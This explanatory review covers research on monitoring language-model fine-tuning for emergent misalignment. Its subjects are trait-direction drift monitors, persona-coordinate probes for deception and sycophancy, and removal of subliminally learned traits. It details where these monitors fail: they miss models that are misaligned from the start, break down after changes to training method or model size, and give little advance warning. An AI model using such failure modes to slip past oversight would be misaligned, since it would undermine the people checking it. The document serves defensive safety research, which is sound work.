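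Overlap between the trait directions could create such an axis by itself. If we flip the signs of sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence, the overlaps are mostly positive. Suppose they are all 0.4 and fine-tuning moves activations in random directions. The covariance matrix of the seven score changes is then proportional to the Gram matrix of the trait directions, whose largest eigenvalue is 1 + 6 × 0.4 = 3.4. The eigenvalues add up to 7, so the first component explains 3.4 / 7 = 48.6% of the variance. With orthogonal directions it would explain 1/7, or 14.3%.

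Nghiem and colleagues ran three checks. The first analyses the drift of the full activations without the traits, which rules out the trait directions creating all the structure. The first component explained 36.9% to 77.9% of the variance in the four models. When they replaced each run's drift with a random vector of the same length, the 95th percentile of the variance it explained was only 12.8% to 24.2%.

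This comparison is too generous because the random version gives each of a model's twelve runs its own direction, although the runs cover only four datasets. If the three runs on each dataset drift almost identically, there are effectively only four directions. With four unrelated directions of equal length, the first component would explain about a third of the variance, and Mistral's 36.9% is barely above that.

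The second check removed the overlaps by Gram-whitening the drift vectors. Within single models, the first component still explained 67.2% to 98.3%. For all 48 runs together, it fell from 78.6% to 56.9%. Whitened random drift would give about 14% with many runs of equal length, so overlap explains only part of the main axis's dominance.

In the third check, the researchers scored random drift along the real, overlapping trait directions. The first component's 95th percentile was 54.5%, below the observed 78.6%, so overlap and unequal drift lengths don't fully explain the observed value. (The 56.9% after whitening isn't comparable with this 54.5%, because the random scores still contained the overlaps.) But real fine-tuning may always favour certain directions, whether or not the data are dangerous, and a comparison with random drift can't rule that out.

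These checks concern the size of the main axis, not its direction. The direction is close to what overlap alone would produce. In the example with equal overlaps, the first component gives all seven traits the same weight, apart from sign, and the observed axis has a cosine of about 0.93 with that combination. The axis barely changed when the researchers left out any one dataset (cosines of at least 0.989) or had GPT-4.1 rewrite the extraction prompts (0.958). This stability is less impressive because the overlaps pull the axis in the same direction every time.

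### Detecting dangerous checkpoints

For each model, Nghiem and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the drift vector. A prediction above 6% counts as an alarm. On the test runs, the forests missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). The AUROC was 0.989, which means a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint had a 98.9% chance of getting a higher prediction than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

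The researchers gave the same task to monitors with other inputs.

| Input | Regression method | Missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Seven traits | Linear (ridge) | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Main axis only | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| One "evil" persona direction | Linear (ridge) | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
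| One "evil" persona direction | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Seven principal components of the drift | Linear (ridge) | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Seven principal components of the drift | Random forest | 58.5% | 0.0% | 0.941 |
| 256 sparse-autoencoder features | Linear (ridge) | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| 256 sparse-autoencoder features | Random forest | 40.1% | 2.0% | 0.963 |
| Length of the full activation drift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |

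A random forest using scores along seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints. With seven directions for traits unrelated to alignment, such as verbosity, humour and warmth, it missed 36.9%. So the choice of directions matters, and the advantage over random directions can't come merely from having seven scores instead of one.

However, the gaps in missed checkpoints overstate how much the methods differ in information. The random forest on principal components missed 58.5% and raised no false alarms, but its AUROC was 0.941. It ranked the checkpoints fairly well but predicted rates that were too low, so a lower alarm threshold would have caught many of the checkpoints it missed. Some of the competing methods were also weak. The sparse autoencoders trained for only a few seconds each, and the evil direction was scored on 20 prompts instead of 115.

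The test was easier than it looks from the number of checkpoints. All 24 runs on the two advice datasets became dangerous, while all 12 runs on number sequences stayed safe and hardly drifted. The length of the drift alone therefore separated dangerous from safe checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.959. The advice datasets also resemble the bad medical advice dataset used for calibration. When calibrated without that dataset and tested on it, the monitors for Qwen and Gemma missed every dangerous checkpoint, and the one for LLaMA missed 85%.

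The monitor seems to need enough examples of dangerous checkpoints for calibration, though not necessarily on the same subject as the ones it has to catch. In a later test, the calibration data contained no harmful advice but did include a dataset of stories endorsing reckless sports, and the monitor missed only 7.6% of the dangerous advice checkpoints. Without the sports data, it missed 68.0%.

The monitor gives little advance warning. In the 24 dangerous test runs, the first alarm came before the model crossed the 6% line in four cases, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The monitor is therefore best used as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints to question.

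### Benign drift

Harmless training can move a model along the same axis as harmful training. In LLaMA and Gemma, fine-tuning on maths problems and on bad medical advice produced drifts that differed only in length. Their directions were nearly the same, each with a cosine of about 0.98 with the main axis. Mistral crossed the 6% line at nine checkpoints during fine-tuning on maths. A falling harmlessness score may partly reflect any departure from the model's usual way of answering.

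Nadaf found something similar by computing the first step of training on several datasets. The first step on benign chat moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code (cosines of 0.0233 and 0.0192). The difference between the insecure code and the same code with an educational framing was only about 7% of the shared effect.

Nghiem and colleagues compared dangerous and benign drift by having GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt used for the reckless sports stories. Models trained on the reckless stories gave 7.4% to 26.4% misaligned answers, depending on the model, while those trained on the safe stories gave at most 0.5%. Yet the drift from the safe stories was 72% as long as the drift from the reckless ones in LLaMA and 65% as long in Qwen. LLaMA drifted further on safe stories (about 0.41 activation lengths) than Mistral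 did on reckless ones (about 0.23), so a single alarm level for drift length could not work across models.

The random forests missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and raised 2 false alarms on 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints. Because the prompts were identical, these results are better evidence than the main test that the seven scores respond to harmful content.

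### Reading the traits one by one

Drift along the main axis does not justify attributing an alarm to the trait that changed most. Two LLaMA runs had both drifted by about 0.49 along this axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers, while the one trained on subtly wrong advice gave 29.2%. Their drift vectors differed in the remaining dimensions, which a score along the main axis does not measure.

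The seven trait scores aren't separate danger signals. A linear model, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results, missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints, while a random forest missed 1.8%. In the sports experiment, the linear model flagged all 45 safe Mistral checkpoints and missed all eight dangerous Qwen checkpoints. A fall in harmlessness may matter only beyond a certain size, or only when honesty falls too, and a random forest can represent such conditions. Because it splits on one score at a time, its predictions could change if joint coefficients or whitened scores replaced the original scores, whereas those of an ordinary least-squares model would not.

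The traits that matter also differ between models. Nghiem and colleagues ranked the traits by how much removing each one worsened detection on the calibration data. The rankings for LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen had a median correlation of only 0.04 between pairs of models, and the best sets of three traits had none in common. Honesty was the most important trait for Mistral and the second least important for the other two. But when the researchers removed traits one after another for all models together, honesty was the last one left, and by itself it missed only 2.8% of dangerous test checkpoints. When trait directions overlap, other traits can supply much of what honesty would have contributed, so honesty may seem unimportant in one analysis even if it is nearly sufficient by itself in another.

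The traits that best describe how models drift are not necessarily the best ones for detecting danger. Harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking best describe the main axis, but a monitor using only those three missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one in LLaMA. A monitor using honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility had four misses and five false alarms, the same as the full set of traits, even though the main axis computed from those three was 45 degrees away from the original.

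The researchers recommend treating the seven traits as joint coordinates, not as separate probes of behaviour. They rated the checkpoints on 140 questions, 20 for each trait, and found that the monitor's predictions tracked the overall safety score well (R² = 0.83). The same ratings could be used to test directly whether the scores can be read trait by trait. For example, they could show whether a fall in the honesty score goes with less honest answers in particular or with worse answers of every kind.

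### When the monitor needs recalibration

Small changes to the procedure can make the 6% alarm level wrong even when they barely affect the ranking of checkpoints. Rewriting the extraction prompts lowered the AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.984 but raised the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8% to 8.8%.

Larger changes to the training method or model affect the monitors more. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the monitors missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, even though the AUROC was still 0.931. Drift builds up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levels off within ten with full fine-tuning. A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, while one calibrated on that model's own runs missed 16.4%. But the transfer to Phi-4, which is the same size, worked without recalibration.

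Long benign training can also cause false alarms. In runs of 626 steps on harmless instructions, an alarm based only on main-axis drift went off at about 69% of checkpoints. The researchers fixed this by adding the number of training steps and the drift per step as inputs, and by including a long benign run in the calibration. The new monitor caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on financial advice, and its false alarm rate was at most 2.8% for any model. A linear classifier given all seven trait scores plus the step number did much worse for LLaMA, with false alarms at 95% of benign checkpoints. Adding scores gives a monitor more ways to depend on details of the calibration runs.

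The monitor failed when the model was already misaligned at the start, even after recalibration. Drift vectors measure change from a starting point, so such a model begins with a score of zero on every trait. The original monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint, and the recalibrated one flagged every checkpoint, safe or dangerous, at the usual 6% level. Small drift shows only that a model has changed little since the starting point, so someone who receives a model of unknown history should test its behaviour first.

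### Probes in persona coordinates

Reducing an activation to a few trait scores may also help monitors detect deception or sycophancy in individual conversations. These monitors often use a linear probe trained on labelled examples. A probe with thousands of inputs and only a few hundred examples can learn features specific to one dataset, such as its format or topic, and then fail on another.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, limit a probe's input to a few scores. For deception, they had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and an archivist. They averaged the activations for each character and computed the principal components of the averages. The first component cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive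 ones. They gave the probe only an activation's scores along the first three components. Principal components are orthogonal, so the projection scores and joint coefficients are equal. The second and third components have no obvious names.

The researchers trained probes on each of five deception datasets and tested them on all five, then did the same for five sycophancy datasets. The persona coordinates improved most results where the training and test datasets differed, especially where ordinary probes had done badly. Some results got worse where the training and test datasets were the same, which would be expected if the ordinary probes had relied on features specific to that dataset. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups. Ordinary probes worked well within each group but poorly between groups, and the persona coordinates improved transfer between groups. A combined set of 25 deceptive,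 sycophantic and harmless characters also helped probes for one behaviour detect the other.

This suggests that prompted personas can help a probe ignore irrelevant features, but the evidence is preliminary. The smallest test set has 22 examples, and an AUROC near 0.5 from 11 positive and 11 negative examples has a standard error of about 0.13. The comparison for single behaviours used a random one-dimensional subspace, which is too weak a control if the persona probe uses three dimensions. A better control would use three components from characters unrelated to deception, such as pirates and accountants. This would test whether the choice of personas matters, much as the humour and verbosity directions did for Nghiem and colleagues. The researchers found broadly similar results in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but tested no other model family.

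### Weighting traits against capabilities

Principal components favour directions that vary a lot between runs, but directions that vary little between runs can be better for finding a trait that nobody has named in advance. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs never mention the trait. For example, a model trained on number sequences can acquire a preference for owls if the model that wrote the sequences was instructed to love owls and both started from the same base model.

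The method works with changes in the model's weights, not with activations. The researchers fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record each weight update. A trait that the teacher puts into everything should appear in all the updates to about the same extent. Capabilities such as arithmetic should vary from one dataset to another. If Δ̄ is the average update and S is the covariance matrix of the updates across datasets, the estimated trait direction is

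S⁻¹Δ̄, rescaled to length 1.

The formula has the same form as linear discriminant analysis. It is a stronger correction than Gram-whitening and uses the actual variation of the updates instead of the overlaps between named directions.

If the scores along a trait direction and a capability direction are uncorrelated across datasets, the formula gives each direction a weight equal to its mean score divided by its variance. Suppose the updates have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 along the trait direction, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5 along the capability direction. The capability is five times as large as the trait in the average update, but the correction gives the trait a weight of 1 / 0.01 = 100 and the capability a weight of 5 / 6.25 = 0.8. Doubling the capability's mean and standard deviation quadruples its variance and halves its weight to 0.4, so a large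 but inconsistent capability is easier to suppress than a small one.

Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the trait direction when the trait is much more consistent than every capability, even if the trait and capability directions overlap. But their assumptions are about projection scores, and overlap makes those assumptions hard to satisfy. Suppose each update is a steady amount of v₁ = (1, 0), the trait, plus an independently varying amount of v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the capability. The trait's projection score then rises and falls with the capability. If the amounts have the means and standard deviations given above, the formula gives a direction close to (0.8, −0.6), the trait's rescaled unique-effect vector, whose cosine with v₁ is 0.8. Removing an update's component along this vector leaves only a multiple of the capability direction, so it works for removing the trait.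 But like other reading directions, it has a side effect when amplified, and here it subtracts some of the capability.

A consistent direction isn't necessarily a trait. With nine updates in a space of about 20 million weights, there is almost always a direction along which all nine have exactly the same score. The researchers therefore call the method a screening procedure, whose result someone still has to interpret. In their experiments, they avoid the problem by testing on held-out data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ten tasks for each of nine animal preferences, estimated the direction from nine tasks, and removed it from the update for the tenth. In every case they could suppress the preference with almost no loss of task performance. When they pushed the update far in the opposite direction, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could reveal a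 trait that nobody had thought to test for. However, all the teachers for an animal had the same instructions, so the traits were about as consistent as they could be.

A similar weighting might improve trait monitoring. One could estimate the covariance matrix of drift vectors from many benign fine-tuning runs and multiply a new drift vector by the inverse of that matrix. This would give little weight to changes that are common in harmless training and make it easier to detect a smaller change that benign runs rarely produce. The matched runs on sports stories would be suitable for a first test.
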